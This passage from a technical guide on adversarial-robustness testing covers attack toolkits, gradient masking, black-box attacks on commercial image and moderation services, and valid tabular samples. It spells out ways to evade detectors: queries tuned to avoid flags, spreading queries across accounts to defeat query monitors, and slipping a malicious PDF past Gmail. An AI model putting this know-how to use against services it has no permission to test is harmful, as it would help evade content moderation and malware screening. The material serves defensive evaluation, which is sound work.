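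Not every implementation called "AutoAttack" includes these four parts. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) *art.attacks.evasion* page, ART's default set contains ordinary PGD and DeepFool but not FAB, and it runs targeted attacks only if the tester turns them on. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with RobustBench figures.

### Robustness curves and sampling error

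The tester can draw a robustness curve, the plot of accuracy against budget from the first section, by running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. With a minimum-change attack, the tester needs only one run and then counts, for each budget, the inputs whose smallest change exceeds it.

The curve's shape also helps show whether the attack worked. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because a sample that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255. If it does rise, the attack missed samples it had found at a smaller budget, and the tester should count those samples at the larger budget too. Accuracy must also reach zero eventually. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% with no attack, then 71%, 58%, 55% and 55% at the four budgets above. The lack of change at the end is suspicious, since doubling the budget should give the attacker many new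 options. Since version 1.5.0, ART has included a tool that draws such curves with PGD and looks for signs of misleading gradients, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0* page.

Each point on the curve also has a sampling error, because the test set is only a sample of the inputs that the service will receive. If a share p of n inputs survives the attack, the 95% interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

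For a robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 inputs, the second term is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 0.031. The true figure for this attack probably lies between 47% and 53%. With 100 inputs the margin is about 10 points, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point. The formula assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply to the first 1,000 files in a folder sorted by date or class.

Running two attacks on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise. If, in a set of 1,000 pictures, the second attack breaks 20 that the first missed, robust accuracy on that set is 2 points lower than the first attack indicated, regardless of sampling error. Very small differences still mean little. Melis and colleagues found that random starting points usually changed success by 0.1 points or less, and 0.1 points is one picture in their test set.

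The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of inputs. If the attack is too weak, a larger test set narrows the interval but doesn't correct the estimate.

### The same attack in different toolkits

Two libraries may not run the same attack equally well. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original code, on nine networks. Five of the networks were for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per picture, enough for 1,000 steps of a simple attack. A wrapper around each network counted the passes, stopped the attack at the limit and kept the smallest successful change.

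The researchers scored each implementation by its "optimality", which compares its robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks achieved together:

optimality = (B − area under this attack's curve) / (B − area under the best curve)

B is the model's clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. It equals the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds within that budget.

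For example, the smallest changes that fooled model A on the three pictures from the toolkit section were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12. The best curve reaches zero at 0.12, and the model got all three pictures right at first, so B is 1 × 0.12 = 0.12. The area under the best curve equals the average of the three changes, 0.05. If a weaker attack needs changes of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.15, the last one counts as 0.12, where the curve ends, so the average is 0.07. Its optimality is (0.12 − 0.07) / (0.12 − 0.05), or about 71%.

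With the l1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and in AdvLib, a library of attacks, but only 26% in ART. The gap was smaller with the more common l-infinity distance, at 97.5% against 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues repeat the l1 comparison in their 2025 summary as a warning about unchecked implementations.

The main cause was ART's default setting, which ran APGD from five random starting points while the other two versions used one. APGD needs a fixed budget, so the benchmark ran it at a series of budgets to find the smallest that worked. ART's extra starts used up the 2,000 passes before the search reached the smaller budgets. ART's version still found an adversarial sample for 98.8% of the pictures when the size of the change didn't matter, so 26% doesn't mean the attack fails three times out of four. A team that tests at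 one budget and allows enough passes for all five starts should see much less of this problem.

ART's later releases don't appear to have changed Auto-PGD's number of random starts, which the documentation still listed as five in June 2026. The NewReleases pages for versions 1.19.0, 1.19.1 and 1.20.0 don't mention Auto-PGD's starting points. *ART 1.19.0* lists new attacks and a change to parallel processing in AutoAttack, *ART 1.19.1* lists small fixes to AutoAttack's reports and to PGD, and the page for 1.20.0 lists no fixes. Testers can set the number themselves, and should when they compare ART with another library.

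ART 1.14.0 also introduced an error in Auto-PGD, whose new cross-entropy loss received the predictions and the correct labels in the wrong order. Version 1.14.1 fixed it, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks flaws in Python packages.

The original code isn't always the safe choice either. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% with the l2 distance and 39.1% with l-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss, which was cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. Other implementations crashed, such as the DeepFool attack in Torchattacks, which failed on batches where a label equalled the number of classes.

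No attack reached 100% optimality, which is another reason to run more than one. Nearly all of the best attacks used only the gradient's direction, not its size, and none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

A large collection of attacks doesn't make up for faulty ones. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform, tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models using 12 measures. Nicholas Carlini published a critique of it the same year, which *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites as evidence that DEEPSEC had errors in its code and in the configuration of its attacks. DEEPSEC also used a single arbitrary budget, according to Cinà and colleagues, so it produced no curves whose shape could have exposed a weak attack.

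### Two controls before looking for faults

When an attack finds few adversarial samples, the tester needs to know whether the model is robust or the attack is broken. In many cases, the tester can find out with two quick runs.

The first uses an undefended model. Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against such a network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and its robust accuracy fell to 0%. If a team's attack leaves a similar network with 30% robust accuracy, the attack or its settings are almost certainly at fault.

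The second run attacks the team's own model with no limit on how much each picture may change. A working attack must then reduce accuracy to zero, since it can replace the whole picture with one from another class. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack changed the label of only about 38% of CIFAR-10 pictures under these conditions, so a low success rate from it would be weak evidence that the model is robust.

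If either control fails, the tester should work through the following four faults in order, starting with the cheapest to check.

### Wrong input range, preprocessing or labels

This fault often shows up as robust accuracy almost equal to clean accuracy, or as a 100% success rate at a tiny budget. The Torchattacks version of APGD requires pixel values from 0 to 1. If the tester passes in values from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 is only about 0.03 of one brightness step, so the attack can hardly change the picture. If the code also clips every value above 1 to 1, it wipes out the picture, and the attack appears to succeed every time.

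Normalisation causes a subtler version of the problem. Many services divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which might be 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who applies the 8/255 budget after this division can change the original picture by only 8/255 × 0.25, or 2/255.

The tester should save a few adversarial samples, convert them back to the service's original units, and use separate code to measure the largest change, which should come close to the budget and never exceed it. The tester should also compare the wrapper's outputs with the service's on unaltered inputs, as recommended in the previous section.

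According to its documentation, ART uses the model's own predictions as labels unless the tester supplies the correct ones. This makes no difference for inputs the model gets right, but when the model is wrong, an untargeted attack pushes it away from its wrong answer and may push it to the right one. The tester could then mistakenly count that input as robust. The tester can avoid this by attacking only the inputs the model gets right and counting the rest as errors.

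### Too few steps

An attack with too few steps stops while the loss is still improving. The simplest way to check for this is to double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls by more than a few inputs, the tester should keep doubling until it stabilizes.

Pintor and colleagues automate the check by recording the best loss so far at every step. They divide the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and flag the attack if the result is 1% or more. For example, if the best loss improved by 5.0 in total and by 0.2 during the last ten steps, the result is 4%, and the attack needs more time.

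Step size also matters. With a budget of 8/255, five steps of 1/255 starting from the original picture can't reach the edge of the budget. If each step is far too large, the attack jumps back and forth, and adding steps doesn't help much. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually stopped improving after a few steps at a fixed step size, so a high step count alone is not evidence of a strong attack.

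Default step counts are often low. APGD takes 10 steps by default in Torchattacks, compared with 100 in AutoAttack. ART's Carlini–Wagner attack allows 10 steps for each value of c. Using too few steps can greatly overstate a model's robustness. An ensemble of networks had a robust accuracy of 48% after 10 steps of PGD, but this fell to 0% when Pintor and colleagues used 100.

### The last result kept instead of the best

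An attack may fool the model at step 60 but drift back to the correct label by step 100. If the code returns only the final point, the tester records a failure even though the attack succeeded. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, which they describe as the four most used Python libraries for such attacks.

The final figures don't show this fault, but a success rate that falls when the tester adds steps strongly suggests it. To test for it, the tester records the model's answer after every step and counts the inputs that the model misclassified at some step but classified correctly at the end. Pintor and colleagues found such hidden successes on 23% of the inputs in the original test of a defence called k-winners-take-all.

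A small wrapper around the attack can fix this without changes to the library, by keeping the best adversarial sample the attack produces and returning it at the end. AutoAttack needs a similar precaution when a team makes samples on one model to use against another, because it returns the unaltered input whenever it fails on the first model.

### Gradient masking

The hardest fault to find is gradient masking, where the model's own gradients mislead the attack even though working adversarial samples still exist. Rounding or JPEG compression can cause this because neither has a useful gradient. Random changes to the input make the gradient point in a new direction each time, and extreme logits shrink it to zero. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how common the problem was by breaking seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning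 conference.

Gradient masking has several warning signs. A single-step attack may beat PGD, or a query-only attack may beat both. Robust accuracy may level off as the perturbation budget grows, and an attack with no budget limit may fail. RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack, which is query-only, leaves it with lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do.

Pintor and colleagues add two direct tests, which they run on ten inputs before the main attack. The first checks whether the gradient is zero or computing it causes an error. The second measures the loss at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 of the input. If the loss differs from its value at the input by 10% or more on average, the gradient is too unstable to follow.

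The fix depends on the cause. If one step has no gradient, the tester can run it normally in the forward pass and treat its slope as 1 in the backward pass, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation. If the defence is random, the tester averages the loss over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation. If the probabilities have reached 0 or 1, attacking the logits avoids the problem.

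Pintor and colleagues tested their method on seven defences. Most of the published figures for these defences were already known to be wrong. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 inputs under the original attack, the better of two APGD runs, and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Main obstacle to the attack | Original attack | Best APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients vanish | 95% | 0% | 1% |
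| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| "Turning a weakness into a strength" | Very small gradients | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | No gradient | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Attack trapped in a "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 3% |

With only 100 inputs, gaps of a few points are within sampling noise, but most of the drops are far larger. APGD without any repairs revealed almost all of the weakness in four of the seven defences. It overestimated the robustness of the other three, most of all JPEG compression, where it could only attack the network without the compression, so its success depended on the samples transferring to the defended model.

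Talluri's April 2026 review describes two cases from 2025 in which researchers found gradient masking in methods that many had trusted. Li and colleagues showed that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. Kassis and colleagues studied diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before the classifier sees it. Earlier tests had calculated the gradients through the generator incorrectly and tried each input only once, although the cleaning is random. With both errors corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

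Talluri proposes testing such defences with at least 50 random draws and offers an automatic screen for masking. The screen was correct for 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed, so a clean result doesn't justify skipping the checks above.

### Adaptive attacks

A general attack can fail against a defence it wasn't designed for. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence, including any detector or cleaning step around the model. Deep neural rejection, for example, adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs. Ordinary PGD raises the loss for the correct label, which may push the input into the reject class, where the service stops it. Pintor and colleagues changed the loss so that the attack also avoided that class.

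To design such an attack, the team lists every component between the input and the final decision and checks that the loss includes each one. It then looks for samples that fool the bare model but not the complete service. If there are many, the attack has left out some part of the defence, and its failure is little evidence of how well the service would resist an attacker who knew about that part.

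Published guidelines have not been enough to make researchers do this. Pintor and colleagues cite a study that found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after a well-known set of guidelines. They also ran APGD without a budget limit on six respected image classifiers, and it still failed on two to ten of the ten inputs, depending on the model. These failures suggest that the models' measured robustness could fall further, though ten inputs are too few to show by how much.

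Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and language-model agents may come to do some of it. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which the best agent broke 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code, while a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so a team could reasonably give one the defence's source code and ask it for an attack. The team can check any sample the agent produces by measuring how much the input was changed and running the model on the sample. If the agent finds nothing, the team has learned little, because the agent may have made any of the mistakes described above.

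## Testing a live service through its interface

A white-box test measures the model alone, but an attacker also has to get past the rest of the service. A photo-moderation service, for example, may shrink and compress each upload before it reaches the model, compare the model's score with a threshold, pass doubtful pictures to a human reviewer, and limit how much one account can upload. Any of these parts can make an attack harder or easier, so the team should also test the whole service through the interface its users have.

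### How the service changes the result

Preprocessing often weakens an attack. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini attacked an ImageNet classifier using only its final labels. The average l2 change they needed rose from 3.7 to 28.5 when the system resized or compressed each image first. Running the attack for longer and tuning its settings didn't close the gap.

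A service might shrink a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from each small block. Only about 5% of the pixels then reach the model, so most of the attacker's changes have no effect.

An attacker who works out the preprocessing can regain the attack strength lost to it. Sitawarin and colleagues used test queries, often only a few hundred, to identify common preprocessing steps, then searched for changes that survive them. When the service cropped the edges of each picture, HopSkipJump, a label-only attack described below, needed an average change of 4.2 if the attacker didn't know about the cropping and 3.6 if they did, the same as against the model without preprocessing.

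Preprocessing can also create a weakness that the model itself doesn't have. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker builds a large picture that turns into a different one when the service shrinks it. The model labels the small picture correctly, so testing the model alone reveals no fault, but the label is wrong for the large picture that people see. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack that exploits the scaling step and the model together, and reports that most existing scaling defences are ineffective against it.

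Human review also changes what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a moderation service blocks pictures that score above 0.8 and sends those between 0.4 and 0.8 to a reviewer. An attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.45 changes the model's yes-or-no answer, but a reviewer will still check the picture.

People catch some attacks that machines miss. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after every security layer had missed them. The study covers only reported messages, so it can't show how many the recipients missed.

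### Permission and copies

A team should test only its own service or one whose owner has agreed to the test. Having an account or a paid API key does not give the team permission to attack the service.

A team testing its own service should still run most of the test on a copy. Thousands of altered inputs can slow the live system, fill the reviewers' queue, or end up in the data for the next round of training. The copy needs the same preprocessing, thresholds and model version as the live service. The team can switch off account bans on the copy, as long as it records when each ban would have happened. After telling the operations staff, it can then send a few of the successful samples to the live service from test accounts to confirm that the copy gives the same answers.

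### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack needs a model similar to the target, or data to train one, but few or no queries to the target itself:

1. Take a public model for a similar task, or train one on inputs that the service has labelled.
2. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on this substitute.
3. Send the resulting samples to the service and count how many fool it.

In *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, Goodman (2020), at Baidu, used a substitute model to attack image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The substitute was ResNet-152, a public image classifier, with only its last layer retrained. Goodman assumed the services were built on similar public networks, so the attack added a term to PGD's loss that pushed the substitute's internal features for the altered picture away from those for the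 original. It fooled each service on roughly 90% or more of 100 cat pictures, with two queries per picture.

Success depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. If few samples transfer, the substitute may be a poor match, so the result is weak evidence that the service is robust.

### Search guided by scores

Score-based attacks need the service to return a confidence score with each answer. The attacker changes part of the input, checks whether the correct label's score has fallen, and keeps the change if it has. Square Attack, which AutoAttack limits to 5,000 queries, works this way. An early query-based attack averaged 104,342 queries per picture, according to *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019).

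LocalSearch changes only a few pixels at a time. It tests how strongly each candidate pixel affects the score, changes the most influential ones, and looks for new candidates nearby. AdvBox's default neighbourhood extends five pixels in each direction from a pixel, forming an 11-by-11 square, so testing every position in it would take 121 queries.

### AdvBox's command-line demonstration

AdvBox includes a demonstration of LocalSearch that requires no programming. Goodman and colleagues give the steps in the 2018 documentation:

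1. Start a prediction server for SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, in a container on the tester's own machine. The server uses GraphPipe, a protocol that lets the attack work in the same way whatever framework the model uses.
2. Run the attack script with the server's address. By default it attacks a picture of a mug, changes five pixels per round and allows up to 200 rounds.
3. Wait for the label to change. The script then saves the altered picture.

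In the example log, the label is still 504 in the third round and changes to 463 in the fourth. In the standard ImageNet numbering, 504 is "coffee mug" and 463 is "bucket". The run took 100.4 seconds, though the time depends on the connection to the server.

The run shows that the tool can attack a model through an interface and that an adversarial sample exists for this picture of a mug. One success is not enough to estimate a success rate, and the log excerpt doesn't include the total number of queries or the size of the change to the picture. The server had no rate limit, blocking threshold or reviewer, and it returned scores that a real moderation service might hide.

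The scores in the log are also oddly low. The leading label scores about 0.0015 in the third round and 0.0013 in the fourth, close to the 0.001 each label would get from an even split among 1,000 labels. The tool may be converting scores to probabilities twice, which would turn an original probability of 0.40 into about 0.0015. A tester should compare the tool's scores with the server's own output before relying on them. The script also saves its result as a JPEG, so the tester should check the label again, as with any converted picture.

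To turn the demonstration into a useful test, the team can replace SqueezeNet with a copy of its own model, put the service's preprocessing in front of it, and attack a few hundred pictures that the service labels correctly. For each picture, the team should record the result, the number of queries and the size of the change.

### Search with labels only

Decision-based attacks need only the model's final answer, such as "accepted" or "blocked". The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts with a heavily altered picture that the model gets wrong. It tries small random moves towards the original and keeps each one that leaves the picture misclassified.

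The Boundary Attack discards every failed move. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, uses the failures as well:

1. Start with a picture that gets the wrong label, such as the original with heavy noise added.
2. Search between this picture and the original, halving the gap each time, to find the boundary where the label changes.
3. Make many small random changes at the boundary. Multiply each change by 1 if the label is wrong and by −1 if it is right, then average them to estimate the gradient's direction.
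4. Move in that direction, halving the step until the label stays wrong, and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose an input has two features and the attack tries four changes in step 3. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the wrong label, while (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give the right one. Multiplying the last two by −1 and averaging all four gives (0.5, 0.5), so the attack raises both features equally.

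*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared such attacks on an ImageNet classifier. It counts a query as "flagged" if the model still gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid. On a moderation service, flagged queries would be the uploads that the service blocks. RayS, the last attack in the table, moves every pixel up or down by the same amount and reverses the direction for one rectangle of pixels at a time.

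| Attack | Target size of change | Median queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | l2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | l2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | l-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | l-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

These query counts depend heavily on the target. An l2 change of 10, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, moves each colour value by about 6.6 of 255 brightness steps. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

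### The cost of flagged queries

A rate limit alone gives little protection against these attacks. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1,752 queries take about a minute and 100,000 take less than an hour.

Blocked uploads are more costly for the attacker, because a few of them can lead to an account's suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the cost of an attack as:

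cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

They then redesigned the attacks to trigger fewer flags. Suppose an attack needs to find the boundary to within one step in 1,000. Repeated halving takes about ten queries, and the service flags about half of them. The attacker can instead start from a picture that the service accepts and move one step at a time towards the original. The search could take up to 1,000 queries, but it ends at the first flag.

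The researchers tested both versions of RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original version needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255, which was noticeable but left the content recognisable. The stealthier version needed 311 queries to reach the same median, but only 79 were flagged. If a normal query costs 1 unit and a flag adds 1,000, the cost falls from 172,225 to 79,311.

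Facebook's published rules at the time imposed a one-day restriction after seven violations. Under such a rule, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25 for one picture. A determined fraudster could obtain that many, though a large campaign would require many more.

The reductions in flagged queries were less useful for l2 attacks. The stealthiest one reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but needed hundreds of times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) estimates that such stealthy attacks need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

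### Monitoring sequences of queries

A service can also look for patterns of queries that suggest an attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of past queries and checking whether a new sequence looks like an attempt to build an adversarial sample. HopSkipJump, for instance, sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which most users don't do. A detector that inspects each input alone could miss this, because every query in the sequence may look harmless.

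Monitoring the sequence of queries complements counting flagged ones. An attacker who changes a picture in small steps avoids flags but sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, which a monitor could catch.

The method has limits. The same paper introduces "query blinding", in which the attacker disguises queries so they no longer look related. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts, which defeats any monitor that keeps a separate history for each account. A transfer attack may send only one picture, leaving no sequence to detect. Ordinary users cause false alarms when they upload many similar photographs in a short time. Storing past uploads, even as short fingerprints, also raises privacy questions.

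The team should therefore switch on the monitor in the copy, run HopSkipJump and RayS against it, and record how many queries each attack makes before the alarm. It should also replay ordinary traffic and count the innocent accounts the monitor flags. For such defences, Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest counting the queries flagged before an attack succeeds.

### Early tests of commercial image services

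Attackers can sometimes do without a search altogether. In their 2019 study, Goodman and Wei altered 100 cat pictures with a few lines of ordinary image-processing code and sent them to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They used four kinds of change, each with four settings:

- random noise of increasing strength
- black and white specks on 1% to 4% of the pixels
- rotation by 45 to 180 degrees
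- a single colour channel or greyscale

The two kinds of noise fooled three of the four services nearly 100% of the time. Amazon's still labelled more than half of the altered pictures correctly, which the researchers attributed to better preprocessing, though they could not inspect the service to check. They also blended each cat picture with a background picture, which fooled all four services almost every time when the cat made up only 10% to 20% of the blend. However, "cat" may no longer be the only correct label for such a picture.

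A bigger problem is that the researchers counted every altered cat with a wrong label as an escape, even if the service had also mislabelled the original. Microsoft's service labelled only 58 of the 100 unaltered cats correctly, so a 100% escape rate there would include 42 pictures that needed no attack. Goodman's 2020 transfer study uses the same baseline and has the same problem.

A separate study, *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), tested detectors including Baidu's own for politicians' faces. Simple image processing fooled the Baidu detector 100% of the time, compared with 82% for a version of the Boundary Attack and 60% for a version of local search. All these results describe services as they were in 2019 or 2020, and the services may have changed since.

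### A test of Gmail in 2025

In a more recent study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested a production service with its owner's permission. They attacked Magika, a model that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another kind of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

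Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail used the same ones, so the researchers could run a white-box attack on their own computers. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from its beginning, middle and end. The researchers changed bytes in places such as comments, where edits would not break the file. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats.

The 90% figure is for the file-type model, not for malware that reaches an inbox. To get past the whole pipeline, the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect, removed its file extension and also disguised it from an older file-type tool. Gmail then delivered it to a second account of their own. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu 22, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first. This delivery proves that malware could get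 through the complete service this way, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

The team then tested secrecy as a defence. Samples made on one substitute model, with at most 10 bytes changed, fooled a retrained model with private weights only 35% of the time. Training more substitutes raised the rate considerably. A stronger defence scrambles the input with a secret key and one round of the AES cipher before it reaches the model. Against this defence, even an attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put this defence into Gmail, though an attacker who obtained the key and weights could still defeat it.

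### Whether real attackers use these methods

Many security practitioners doubt that attackers will go to this much trouble. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial samples or gradients. They also ran the study of a commercial phishing detector mentioned in the first section. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages (NIST's summary gives 4,600). Most were unlike anything in the training data, and others used tricks fraudsters have known for decades.

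Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The researchers conclude that an attacker's time can matter more than the number of queries. They also describe Facebook's spam filter, whose four layers combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer.

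*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders attacking a network intrusion detection system have neither its gradients nor an interface to query, and that simple blind changes to traffic are a more practical threat.

The phishing study could have missed successful gradient attacks because it examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Such an attack could make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would then never reach an analyst. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't prove that no such attacks occurred.

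Advocates of worst-case testing reply that a defence should also withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the gradient-masking study from the previous section, makes this argument. The Gmail study is more direct evidence for deployed services. Nasr and colleagues agree that adversarial samples are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but Magika's weights were public, so standard gradient methods were easier than hiding the malware from a specialised scanner.

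Teams should choose tests according to which successful attack on their particular service would take the least effort. Most should start with crude changes such as noise, rotation and cropping, along with the tricks their own fraud analysts already see, because these take little effort to test and attackers are known to use some of them. White-box and transfer tests should get equal priority if the service uses a public model, even a retrained one, or if a single successful attack would do serious harm. For a private model behind several other checks, label-only attacks on the full copy of the service give a more realistic estimate of the effort an outsider would need, while white-box tests show how much the service depends on keeping its weights secret.

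## Making valid samples for tables, text and program files

Projected gradient descent (PGD), run against a loan model, can produce an application that has a term of 36.4 months and lists the applicant as 90% tenant and 10% homeowner. The model will score this record, but no applicant could submit it. PGD limits only how far a sample is from the original, which is enough to keep an image valid but not a loan record.

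### Why a small distance is not enough

Two table rows can be a small distance apart and still differ in an important way. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column differs, so the l0 distance is 1, but the applicant is now a worse risk and the lender would be right to refuse the loan. Similarly, adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and one wrong byte can stop a program from running.

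The rules that keep a table row valid fall into three groups:

- Some fields are out of the attacker's reach, such as a date of birth.
- Each field has a type and a range. An age is a whole number, and a category takes exactly one of its permitted values.
- Some fields depend on others. Total debt, for instance, equals mortgage debt plus card debt.

Models usually receive categories in one-hot form, with a column for each possible value, a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. A gradient attack treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it can produce an invalid record, such as a person who is part tenant and part homeowner.

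Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models and found that 44 enforced at least some rules of this kind, but only 13 enforced all three. Eleven studies considered whether an altered record would look plausible to an expert, and six considered whether the correct label stayed the same. A published success rate for a tabular attack therefore means little unless the reader knows which rules the attack followed.

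Kireev and colleagues, whose work the review covers, argue that the correct label does not have to stay the same, because an attack is a real threat whenever the attacker reaches their goal with a feasible record. This standard is reasonable for measuring a lender's losses, but it works less well for training data, since each sample needs a correct label.

### A loan record, field by field

Before generating samples, the team should write down who controls each field. The record below is invented, but its fields resemble those in the American loan company Lending Club's public data, which several studies in this section use.

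| Field | Value | Who sets it | Can the applicant change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | Applicant | Yes |
| Term | 36 months | Applicant, from a choice of 36 or 60 | Yes |
| Stated income | $52,000 | Applicant | Yes, unless the lender checks it |
| Yearly interest rate | 12% | Lender | No |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | Formula | Only through other fields |
| Open credit accounts | 8 | Credit bureau | No |
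| Total credit accounts | 15 | Credit bureau | No |

The instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

For a loan of L = $10,000 at a monthly interest rate of r = 0.01 over t = 36 months, the instalment is $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the instalment falls to $298.93. A record with an amount of $9,000 and an instalment of $332.14 is impossible, even though it is closer to the original than the valid $9,000 record by any of the usual distances. A record with 16 open accounts out of a total of 15 is also impossible.

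### Changing the vector or changing the object

A model's input is a feature vector, a list of numbers the service calculates from a real object such as an application, an email or a program. Most attacks change the vector directly, but an attacker has to change the object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these two settings the feature space and the problem space.

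Getting from an altered vector back to an object is often hard. The PDF detectors in the first section counted keywords, and many different files share the same counts, while some combinations of counts may match no working file at all. Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an attack on real objects should specify:

1. Which changes the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
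2. What must stay the same, such as the program's behaviour.
3. What would make the object look genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Which ordinary cleaning steps the change must survive, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

A real change can also alter features the attacker didn't intend to alter. An attacker who adds a function call to an app must supply its parameters and import the code it depends on, and each addition may alter more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these "side-effect features". They can raise or lower the model's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. The loan applicant has the same problem if the lender offers a different interest rate on $9,000 than on $10,000.

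Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if an attack on its feature vector exists within the constraints that real objects impose. The reverse holds if the attacker can also give the features any permitted values, as with pixels. A feature-space test is therefore a useful first screen, but it tends to overstate the danger because some of the vectors it finds match no real object. It can also understate the danger if the tester freezes a field that attackers can change.

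Attacks can still be practical despite the gap between the two spaces. Pierazzi and colleagues built an automatic attack that moves working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. It evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version, and took only a few minutes per app on average.

### Attacks that follow the rules as they search

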